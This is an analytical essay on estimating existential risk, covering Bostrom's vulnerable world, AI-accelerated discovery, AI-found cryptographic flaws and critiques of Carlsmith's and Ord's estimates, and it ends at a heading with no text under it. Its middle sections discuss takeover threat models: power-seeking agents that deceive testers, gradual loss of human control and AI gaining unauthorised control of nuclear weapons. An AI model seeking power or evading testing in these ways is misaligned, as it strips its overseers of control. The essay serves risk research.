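Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough away from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which is roughly the present state of the world, has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing things that almost everyone opposes. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual", a term unrelated to the residual in a risk assessment.

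He describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain strong incentives to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed |
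| 2b | A great many people gain incentives to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up | A climate so sensitive that emissions warm it by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
| 0 | Well-meaning people use a technology that has a hidden risk | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter |

In the first type, a more destructive technology can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

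Only Type 0 requires that people fail to foresee the danger. In the other three types, people may foresee it and still be unable to stop it, so someone can believe Bostrom's hypothesis without believing that unforeseen risk is large.

Bostrom is unsure whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He does not think it implies that civilisation is doomed, because much stronger policing and global governance could move the world out of the default condition. He gives no probability or date, so the dangerous capabilities might arrive long after 2120.

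His threshold for devastation is also well below existential catastrophe. He counts any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Losing 15% of humanity would be more than twice the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 flu together, but civilisation could still recover. Bostrom defines a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes but mostly sets it aside.

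*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), calls the opposite of Bostrom's view the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Nielsen sees a range of positions between the two, and warns against dismissing Bostrom's view because it sounds far-fetched. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, wrongly declared "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

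### The urn in numbers

If every invention independently has the same chance p of being ruinous, the product formula for n inventions becomes:

chance of ruin = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each invention has a 0.1% chance of causing ruin, the chance of ruin is 9.5% after 100 inventions and 63% after 1,000. Any fixed chance above zero makes ruin almost certain if people invent enough things.

Bostrom gives no value for p, the chance that any one invention causes a catastrophe. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 would require p to be about 1 in 3,000 if a century brings 100 inventions, or about 1 in 30,000 if it brings 1,000. Nobody knows how to count inventions. A smartphone could count as one or several dozen, but the choice should not affect the actual danger.

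Suppose that a century's worth of discovery at the ordinary pace carries Ord's 1 in 30 risk, however long it takes. If AI brings about ten centuries' worth in the next hundred years, the chance of avoiding an unforeseen catastrophe is 29/30 to the power of ten, or 71%. The risk rises from Ord's 3.3% to about 29%.

This result needs all of the following assumptions:

- Ord's figure is right, and it describes a century at the ordinary pace. His estimate for AI assumes even odds of machines more intelligent than humanity, so he may already have allowed for some acceleration.
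- AI makes discovery ten times as fast and keeps it that fast for the whole century.
- Unforeseen risk depends on how much people discover, and not on how many years pass or how many wars and political crises those years contain.
- The discoveries that AI brings forward are as likely to be dangerous as earlier ones, and the dangers are as severe.
- Surviving one century's worth of discovery reveals nothing about the next, so the risk is 1 in 30 each time.
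- People protect themselves against each new danger as well as they would have done with ten times as long to prepare.
- No other catastrophe ends discovery first, and the new dangers belong in the row for unforeseen risks and not in the row for AI.

The risk depends as much on the starting estimate as on the pace of discovery. Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate of 0.1% for unknown consequences rises to only 1.0% after ten centuries' worth of discovery.

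Under these assumptions, AI brings forward dangers that people would otherwise have met by about the year 3020, without making any discovery more dangerous. The risk for this century rises nearly ninefold, but the chance that humanity eventually falls victim to one of these discoveries is 29% at either pace.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will more likely than not drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, starting soon after AI systems can do as much research as people do. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a thousandfold increase in research effort over a decade would produce a century's worth of progress, and they raise this to ten-thousandfold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.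 On their conservative projection, AI research capability would grow ten-billion-fold in the same decade, far more than they estimate is needed.

They do not predict that this pace would last for a century. The pace is the only assumption behind the 29% result that the table changes. The third row uses their model's figure of 300 years of progress in a decade, before they allow for experiments and equipment.

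| Pace of discovery over the hundred years | Centuries' worth of discovery | Unforeseen risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary throughout | 1 | 3.3% |
| 100 years of progress in one decade, otherwise ordinary | 1.9 | 6.2% |
| 300 years of progress in one decade, otherwise ordinary | 3.9 | 12.4% |
| Ten times as fast throughout | 10 | 29% |

A single fast decade of the kind they consider likely would therefore roughly double Ord's figure.

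MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the acceleration to be uneven, with the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can rely on reasoning and simulation, and slower progress in particle physics and drug development. They would still count the overall advance as a century's worth if some fields made no progress. Compared with past centuries, more of the new dangers might be designed on a computer, and fewer might be accidents in large physics experiments. Nobody knows whether that mix would be more or less dangerous.

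Human decisions would not speed up to match the pace of discovery. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the events of the past hundred years had taken ten, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. This is the best reason to think that 29% could be too low for a tenfold pace, since that estimate assumes people handle each danger as well in a tenth of the time.

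MacAskill and Moorhouse list many challenges that rapid progress might bring, including new weapons, seizures of power and disputes over resources in space. They say the list leaves out technologies that nobody has imagined, "which might be most of them", and that new concepts are even harder to predict than new technologies. They think that in 1925 even someone trying hard could not have come close to foreseeing many of the major developments of the next century. This seems too strong a claim about the dangers, some of which Butler and Wells had already described.

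They give no probability for unforeseen dangers. They expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years, but do not argue that fast progress is worse overall than slow progress.

### The weaknesses AI found in cryptography

Between July and December 2026, AI systems revealed several weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital information private and secure. This shows how quickly AI can find hazards that experts have missed. The case is not existential, since broken encryption can expose secrets and money but would not by itself end civilisation.

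The first was in HAWK, a method of signing digital messages that was designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was not yet in use, but it was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the one researcher who guided the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest keys, the expected amount of computation needed for an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

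The same model improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. It found the method in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic expects such checking to become the bottleneck.

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack, found by unreleased Claude models, on the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest keys, but the group expects someone to improve it soon. The group also found that other results in the same release strengthened the case for a related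 family of systems. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), remained confident in its new standards but told organisations to move to them faster and called for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections.

Another set of discoveries concerned cryptography already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies disclosed them on 2 December and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies had told the government and did not publish their methods.

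These flaws resemble the dangers that Dickens describes as already possible but unnoticed. Faster discovery can expose old hazards as well as create new ones. Two companies found such flaws independently, so a third developer could probably find them too, and might not report them.

In other ways cryptography is an unusually favourable case. Cryptographers have always expected people to attack their systems, and they had already built replacements that rest on different mathematics. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their systems to them until the first half of 2027. There would be no such replacement ready for a danger that nobody had foreseen. Cryptography also suits AI because a model can test many attacks on a computer. Confirming or using a danger in biology would usually require laboratory work, which is slower.

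### Would defences keep up?

One objection to the 29% figure is that AI would also speed up defences. If protective technology made each discovery half as dangerous, ten centuries' worth of discoveries would carry a 15.5% risk. To keep the century's risk at 3.3%, each discovery would have to be about a tenth as dangerous as before.

MacAskill and Moorhouse mention some known means of protection, including ultraviolet lighting that could protect people indoors from airborne germs, stockpiles of protective equipment, and systems that detect new pathogens. They also cite evidence that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. In *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Dickens considers the possibility that a powerful and friendly AI could remove nearly all human-made risk, which would make unforeseen dangers irrelevant. He adds that future technology might still create dangers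 that even such an AI could not foresee or prevent. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer this kind of optimism by arguing that some challenges will arise before anyone has an AI capable of solving them.

Nielsen points out that markets supply too little protection, because safety benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Bostrom notes that an adequate defence against some weapons may never be possible.

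AI could also reveal dangers before anyone can use them. The attack on HAWK, for example, came to light before anyone depended on the scheme, and biologists recognised the danger of mirror life at least a decade before anyone could build it. Such warnings are most useful when a danger takes much longer to build than to think of. That gap is small for a broken cipher, because an attacker needs little beyond the method. AI could narrow the gap for physical technologies by speeding up engineering as well as science.

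### What is in the urn?

The formula wrongly treats inventions as independent draws. Bostrom suggests more realistic urns. The balls might have textures that hint at their colour, so people could leave suspicious ones alone. Strings might connect some balls, because one invention leads to others, and people might be able to reach some balls only after drawing others. In such an urn, inventors could also try to draw the protective balls first.

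Nielsen observes that dangerous new weapons usually come from people who understand a subject well enough to know where to look, and rarely from chance. A weapons programme with capable AI might therefore find a black ball much sooner than it would by drawing at random, while careful researchers with the same AI might avoid it.

Independence also fails because nobody knows whether the urn contains any black balls. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it contains none, and a 10% chance that every century's worth of discovery carries a one in three risk of unforeseen ruin. The risk over one century's worth is then 3.3%, which matches Ord's figure. Over ten centuries' worth it is 9.8%, rather than the 29% that independence would imply, because it can never exceed the 10% chance that the urn contains black balls. The more an assessor doubts that ruinous inventions exist, the less a faster pace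 of discovery should raise the estimate.

Inventions so far offer little help with what the urn contains. In *a toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer tries Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If people have made n inventions without drawing a black ball, the rule gives this chance of drawing at least one in the next m:

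chance of a black ball = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

The chance is about 9% if the coming century brings a tenth as many inventions as all of history, and about 50% if AI helps people make as many as in all of history.

The writer warned that the model might be too simple to be useful. Its main weakness is that Laplace's rule treats every proportion of black balls as equally likely before the first draw, which implies a 50% chance that more than half of all inventions are ruinous. An assessor who starts by believing that black balls are very rare will get a far lower estimate from the same history.

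## What do step-by-step models of AI catastrophe leave out?

For AI, the largest risk in Ord's table, some researchers have described how a catastrophe would unfold and estimated the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. A step-by-step model multiplies these probabilities. The product is the probability of catastrophe by that one route, so it leaves out every other way that AI could cause one.

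### Six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will take power from humans and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He was concerned with systems, called advanced agents in the table, that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

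| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build advanced agents at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed agents seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
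| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure comes from Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress. He gave the second premise 80% because planning and strategic awareness should help with many tasks people want AI to do, though collections of specialised systems might do those tasks instead.

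He found the third harder to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build an agent that would never seek unintended power in any situation, but an agent only has to behave well in the situations it meets. Developers might train out most of the power-seeking they can observe, and testing might catch much of the rest unless the agent deceives them.

If the third premise holds, he expected less responsible developers to deploy risky agents and others to follow to keep up. But smaller accidents would probably come first as a warning, and almost everyone has reason to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. Such a mistake would cost about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still far from disempowering humanity, so he put the fifth premise at only 40%. He had thought little about the sixth premise.

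Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the results ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises.

### Ord's two steps

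Ord's 10% estimate for AI involves far fewer steps. He multiplies a 50% chance that machines become more intelligent than humanity by a 20% chance that people then lose control. He told Wiblin and colleagues that humans, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, control their own future because of their unusual abilities to think, communicate and work together. A machine with greater abilities could take that control away.

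Carlsmith's first two premises multiply to 52%, almost the same as Ord's first step. Carlsmith's last four multiply to 9.9%, about half of Ord's second step, so nearly all of the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and Ord's 10% comes from what they expect to happen once the machines exist. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain and accepts the other four figures would put the total at 9.9%. The comparison with Ord is rough, because his estimate runs to 2120 and his machines have to surpass humanity as a whole.

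Ord does not specify how humanity would lose control, so his chain of steps leaves out fewer of the ways it could happen. Carlsmith's premises make his estimate easier to dispute piece by piece, but each added detail excludes some futures that could also end badly.

### Correcting for the missing routes

Let c be the probability that the whole chain happens, and r the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by any other route if the chain fails. The chain either happens or fails, so:

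total AI risk = c + (1 − c) × r

Using the product of the steps as the total risk sets r to zero. If c is 5.1%, an r of 2% raises the total to 7.0%, and an r of 5% raises it to 9.9%.

| Probability of the chain | Total if r is 2% | Total if r is 5% | Share from other routes if r is 2% | Share from other routes if r is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 66% | 83% |
| 5.1% | 7.0% | 9.9% | 27% | 48% |
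| 10% | 11.8% | 14.5% | 15% | 31% |
| 40% | 41.2% | 43.0% | 3% | 7% |

Estimating r, the probability of catastrophe by other routes, matters most when the product is reassuringly low. If an assessor puts the chain at 40%, an r of 2% adds little to the total risk, but if they put it at 1%, the same r roughly triples the risk.

One way to estimate r, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by another route if Carlsmith's chain of premises fails, is to consider which premise fails first. Carlsmith's figures imply a 48% chance that at least one of the first two premises fails, a 31% chance that the third is the first to fail, and a 16% chance that a later one is. In the first group of futures, advanced agents either do not exist or are not worth building, so AI can probably do less harm. If other routes carried no risk in that group and a 5% risk in the other two, r would be about 2.5%. For r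 to be 5%, the risk in the other two groups would have to be about 10%.

Carlsmith calls the product of his six premises' probabilities a lower bound. He would add "a percentage point or two" for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises, which implies an r of 1% to 2%, though he describes the adjustment as "especially unprincipled".

### Routes outside the chain

Some of those scenarios closely resemble the original. Developers might accidentally release a dangerous agent that did not look attractive to deploy, or build one out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. A system that falls short of Carlsmith's definition might also seek power. But he left two larger groups of catastrophes out of both the 5% and the extra percentage point or two: those where AI gives power to the wrong people, and those where a misaligned system, meaning one whose objectives differ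 from what its designers intended, destroys humanity's potential without seeking power.

Misuse can lead to catastrophe even if the third premise of Carlsmith's model is false. An AI system that reliably does what its owner wants is safer in Carlsmith's sense, but it is also more useful to a would-be dictator. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. They also list careless organisations and competitive pressure to deploy. Carlsmith's model partly covers these two, since he counts pressure from competitors as a reason to believe the fourth premise.

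Gradual loss of control is a clearer omission. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people and institutions handing decisions to automated systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until nobody can realistically challenge the results or take the decisions back. This could happen without any agent seeking power or any trillion-dollar disaster, so the fourth premise could be false even though humanity had permanently lost control of its future.

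AI could also start a war. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) includes military escalation among four examples of catastrophic AI risk, and mentions unauthorised control of nuclear arsenals. Carlsmith's chain could cover such a war if an AI agent seized the weapons to gain power, but it would not cover one that began because a human used AI to seize them.

### Does multiplying many steps make the risk look too small?

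In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that Carlsmith's method would give low answers on almost any subject. He says people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near one half, so an argument with n steps ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares calls this pattern the multi-stage fallacy, a term from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky.

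The multiplication itself is sound. For any three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The probabilities of the later steps are the hard ones to judge. If the early steps have come true, whoever predicted them probably understood something important, and whatever caused them may also make the remaining steps more likely. People who don't imagine that the early steps have already happened give the later ones too little probability.

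Soares found signs of the problem in his own answers. He gave three broad steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for Carlsmith's six premises multiplied to 69%, although both chains were supposed to describe the same catastrophe. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had tried to keep his figures consistent across the versions, so the agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference.

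Carlsmith replied to Soares that some predictions do require many things to happen, such as someone winning the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, being struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Treating that as a single step would hide how unlikely it is. He accepted part of the criticism and was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because trillion-dollar damage and total loss of control might tend to occur in the same futures. To raise his overall estimate to 10% by changing that premise alone, he would have to increase its probability from 40% to about 78%.

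Soares also showed that multiplying a chain of conditions can make survival look unlikely. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take safety seriously. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without meeting all three, which applies the correction for omitted routes to survival. If humanity had a 50% chance of surviving whenever a condition failed, its total chance of survival would be 61%. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a related complaint, that Carlsmith's framing may bias readers towards low estimates of risk because it focuses on avoiding catastrophe rather than reaching a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely.

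The fallacy makes c too low, while the omission sets r to zero. Soares alleged both errors, and put some extra probability on accidental deployment and on "weird and surprising violations" of Carlsmith's conditions. Carlsmith doubted that routes outside his premises supplied anywhere near half of the power-seeking risk. If they supplied half, r would be 5.4%. At Soares's c of 77%, an r of 5% adds only about one percentage point, so most of their disagreement is about c.

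### A typical risk and an average risk

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates used Carlsmith's structure to argue that the risk is probably lower than people think. He surveyed 42 people interested in the subject, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He asked how likely each step would be after the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), with no deadline for the catastrophe. The average answers multiply to 18.7%, but Bates's best estimate is 1.6%, and he concludes that the risk from out-of-control AGI is more likely than not to be below 3%.

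He gets this result by treating the probability of each step as uncertain. A single low factor makes the whole product low, so most combinations of plausible answers give a small risk and a few give a very large one.

For example, suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. In one of the eight equally likely cases, all three chances are 90% and the risk is 72.9%. In the other seven the risk is 8.1% or less, and in four of those it is below 1%. The average over all eight is 12.5%.

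Someone who cannot tell which world they live in should put the overall risk at the average, 12.5%, because they might live in the bad world. Bates's figures describe a typical world. He thinks the average does little to help people design good strategies, and that funders should spend more on finding out whether the actual risk is high or low. That seems reasonable, but the average is the right figure for a table like Ord's, where each row is an assessor's overall probability.

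The claim about 3% also depends on the risk from other routes to AI catastrophe. If those routes carried a 3% risk in every world, the total risk would be at least 3% in all of them, however many steps the chain had.

Bates's estimate for out-of-control AGI leaves out deliberate misuse. His respondents gave an average probability of 62.5% that nobody would deliberately give AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The estimate therefore excludes the remaining 37.5% chance that somebody would. If the later steps were just as likely in that case, misuse would add 11.2 percentage points to the 18.7% estimate. The true addition could be much smaller, since a deliberate attempt might fail and some respondents found the questions ambiguous, but this possibility is large enough to need its own estimate.

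Bates also asked directly for the probability that out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe. The average answer was 23.2%. Among the self-described experts it was 39.1%, compared with 29.6% from multiplying their average answers for each step. If omitted routes explained the whole gap, r would be 5.5% for the full group and 13.5% for the experts. But the multi-stage fallacy could produce the same gap, and so could averaging. If the same people give higher probabilities for every step, the average of their individual products is higher than the product of the average answers.

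His analysis covers uncertainty about the size of each factor, but not about whether the model has the right steps and routes. He warns that his results "only hold under quite specific structural assumptions". He planned a follow-up essay on structural uncertainty and expected its conclusions to be more conventional.

### Looking for the omitted routes

Carpenter and colleagues propose a routine for finding routes to AI catastrophe that nobody has modelled. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The organisers publish the story with a revised estimate of risk, then begin another story. The routine is based on an exercise in which American insurers estimated their losses from a fictional radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. In one of the AI stories, a terrorist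 uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.

The proposal sorts events into those that people have observed, those they have imagined, and those known to God alone. Each new story moves an event out of the last group, where nobody can estimate it, into the imagined group, where underwriters can. The expected loss from an imagined event is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. An analyst who does not use the routine might still notice a share π of the imagined events, and would then miss:

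missed loss = (1 − π) × frequency × average cost

A hypothetical event that costs $500 billion and happens once a century has an expected loss of $5 billion a year. An analyst with a π of 30% would miss $3.5 billion of that.

Keeping writers and underwriters apart should limit exaggeration, since the underwriters have no stake in the story and can give it a probability close to zero. This may not be enough, because the underwriters still have to read the details, and support theory predicts that a detailed description will seem more likely than a vague one. The mathematical model also assumes that nobody forgets a recorded scenario, but biologists neglected the 1992 warning about mirror life for decades.

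Carpenter and colleagues deliberately exclude from their estimate any event that nobody has imagined. They warn that analysts who speculate systematically might become overconfident and underestimate the risks they still haven't thought of. Their method could therefore produce numbers for some of the routes to catastrophe that step-by-step models omit, but not for the rest. Those numbers would also measure losses, so an existential risk assessor would still have to judge whether humanity could recover.

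Recovery is central to Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis, published in October 2026. They ask what would have to go wrong at each stage and what might stop it. In a sudden catastrophe, an AI-related failure would have to cause real harm, spread, escape attempts to stop it, grow to the scale of civilisation and then prevent any recovery. Evidence for one stage does not establish the next. For example, an AI system that could crash the world economy would still need a way to kill all the survivors or stop them from rebuilding.

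They divide the total into two parts:

existential risk = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without that catastrophe)

Here "no recovery" means that humanity goes extinct, permanently loses the ability to sustain civilisation, or permanently loses control of its future. If a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe had a 20% chance of happening and humanity had a 90% chance of recovering from it, the first part would be 2%. The second part includes gradual loss of control, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who drops it must explicitly assume that it is zero. This second part corresponds to (1 − c) × r in the correction to Carlsmith's chain.

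A catastrophe of the specified kind either happens or does not, so every route to an existential outcome, including those nobody has thought of, belongs in one of the two parts. But Sienicki and Sienicki estimate neither part. Among these works, only Carlsmith's report gives a direct figure for the risk outside its own chain, and that figure, a percentage point or two, covers only AI that seeks power.

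## Are some dangers counted twice?

Two rows in a table of risk estimates overlap when a single future would count as a catastrophe under both, and combining them then overstates the total risk. An assessor who adds an allowance for routes to catastrophe that a model of AI risk omits therefore needs to check that no other row already includes them. Ord's row for unforeseen dangers could overlap with several other rows in his table.

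### Unforeseen dangers and "other" dangers

Ord describes the five dangers in the "other" row, so in principle none of them can also be in the unforeseen row. Readers still confuse the two rows. In the interview by Wiblin and colleagues, Wiblin called the 1 in 30 estimate the risk from "other" causes, then described it as the risk from unknown unknowns.

Some entries in Ord's list overlap because it mixes causes, such as nanotechnology, with outcomes, such as a permanent dystopia. An invention that nobody has thought of could produce a dystopia. If some new surveillance technology allowed a government to rule forever, Ord could file that future under dystopia or under unforeseen risks. Bostrom avoided this in 2002 by sorting catastrophes by outcome. Badly programmed superintelligence appears twice in his lists, once as a cause of extinction and once as a cause of a poor future, but no single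 future fits both entries.

The "other" row is only 2%, so counting it twice would have a limited effect on Ord's total. Even if the unforeseen row already included all of it, removing the duplicate would lower the total only from 17.8% to 16.2%.

### How broad are the headings?

When Wiblin asked what was left after computing, the life sciences and physics, Koehler jokingly suggested "Killer philosophy". A serious version appears in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), which lists ideas that encourage their own spread, such as ideologies, among the mechanisms that could carry a disaster around the world.

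Ord's headings are also much narrower than Wiblin's three sciences. Nuclear war, for example, is one of many things that physics makes possible. Avin and colleagues chose eight scenarios as familiar and plausible, including the shock that could follow if people started cooling the planet artificially and then stopped. Ord's table has no separate row for that shock, but it could go under climate change or other environmental damage. The headings overlap with the unforeseen row only if Ord had the whole of each science in mind when he chose his numbers.

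### Inventions made by AI

Suppose an AI system designs a kind of weapon that nobody had imagined, and a government uses it. The danger was both unforeseen and a result of AI. The calculation in which faster discovery raises unforeseen risk to 29% puts such inventions in the unforeseen row. An assessor who uses that calculation, and has already raised the AI row because AI speeds up dangerous research, would count them twice.

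In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, Ord discusses AI's effect on biology as part of pandemic risk. He warns that faster progress in biology may create new risks more quickly, and that language models may help more people make pathogens. His placement suggests that a danger belongs in the row for whatever does the damage, regardless of what designed it. A new weapon that people use would then go in the unforeseen row, while one that an AI system uses to seize power would go in the AI row.

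The same rule covers causes that act through other causes. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change raising international tension and so triggering an AI race. Aird (2020) records a rough guess by Ord that removing climate change would lower the total by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, though Ord's row for climate change is only 0.1%. Ord also thinks that war between great powers effectively contributes more than a percentage point, at least ten times his figure for nuclear war. Most of that contribution must already be in the rows for AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, so giving great-power war its own 1% row would count most of it twice.

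### Surprises already inside a row

Some rows for known dangers contain their own small allowance for unknown effects. Ord told his interviewers that he found it hard to see why a nuclear winter would end civilisation in New Zealand, and that he worried mainly about effects nobody had modelled. In the 2024 talk he said there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction. Much of his 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war must therefore be an allowance for undiscovered effects and for larger future arsenals. An assessor who cites the late discovery of nuclear winter as a reason to raise both the nuclear row and the row for unforeseen risks counts the same evidence twice, though the nuclear row is only 0.1%.

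Double counting matters more for AI. Ord's 20% chance of losing control does not depend on any particular route, so it already covers routes that nobody has described. Raising the estimate for unforeseen risks because AI might surprise people would count those routes again. Carlsmith's 5.1% covers a single chain of events, so an assessor who uses it needs to add an allowance for other routes.

### What does Ord's AI row cover?

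In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird distinguishes five kinds of AI catastrophe. The right-hand column below shows where else in Ord's table each might fit.

| Kind of AI catastrophe | Other possible place in the table |
|---|---|
| The system does not try to do what its operators want, and may seize power | None |
| The system tries to do what they want but makes a catastrophic mistake | The row for whatever does the damage |
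| The system does what they want, and they are malicious or hungry for power | Dystopias, in the "other" row, or engineered pandemics |
| The system pursues what humanity thinks it values, and humanity is mistaken | Dystopias |
| A system that is not an agent upsets something else, such as nuclear strategy | Nuclear war |

If Ord's 1 in 10 covers all five kinds of AI catastrophe, his AI row may overlap with several others. If it covers only some of them, he might have considered the rest negligible, but Aird doubted this because the table even has a row for stellar explosions, at one in a billion. The remaining possibility is that some kinds of AI catastrophe matter but Ord didn't estimate them anywhere.

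The evidence is mixed on which he meant. Ord said in 2024 that his book had focused on Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI agent seizes power. This favours a narrow reading. But he also said that the scenario did not directly apply to language models, which are not inherently agents, and he still thought that none of his numbers had moved far. If the 10% covered only that scenario, one might expect it to have dropped. This is weak support for a broader reading, though, because Ord expected people to build agents out of language models and was alarmed by the race between large companies.

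The gap could be much larger than any of the overlaps. Aird tentatively thought that the first four kinds might all contribute substantially, and that none mattered more than the other three combined. Suppose he was right and Ord's 10% covers only systems that do not try to do what their operators want. Together, the other three kinds would then pose a risk of at least another 10%. If they are independent of the rest of the table, the total rises from 17.8% to at least 26%, minus whatever the "other" row already includes.

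Borrowing someone else's AI estimate can leave a similar gap. Aird notes in his database that James Fodor's 0.05% estimate covers one pathway and excludes misuse and competition between powerful AI systems. The database's estimate of about 5% from the AI researcher Rohin Shah covers only AI that works against humans. An assessor who puts either number in Ord's AI row may unknowingly reduce the range of risks it covers, and some of the apparent fall in risk would come from that narrower scope.

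### How much does an overlap change?

If a third of Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers is already counted in other rows, removing it reduces the unforeseen row to 1 in 45, or 2.2%. The product formula then gives a total of 16.9%.

| Version of Ord's table | Total risk | Unforeseen share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 17.8% | 18% |
| A third of the unforeseen row is a duplicate, removed from that row | 16.9% | 12% |
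| The same duplicate, removed from the AI row | 16.8% | 19% |
| The whole unforeseen row is a duplicate | 15.0% | 0% |
| AI row misses a further 2% of risk | 19.5% | 16% |

Removing the duplicate from the unforeseen row cuts that row's share of the sum by almost a third but lowers the total by only about 5%. Double counting therefore gives little reason to doubt Ord's total of 1 in 6, but much more reason to doubt that unforeseen dangers make up 18% of the risk.

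The share assigned to unforeseen dangers also depends on an arbitrary choice, since an assessor can remove the same duplicate from either row. Removing it from the AI row slightly increases that share. Anyone using the share to divide a research budget would first have to decide whether a surprising invention by an AI system is a problem for AI specialists.

### Dangers that come too late to matter

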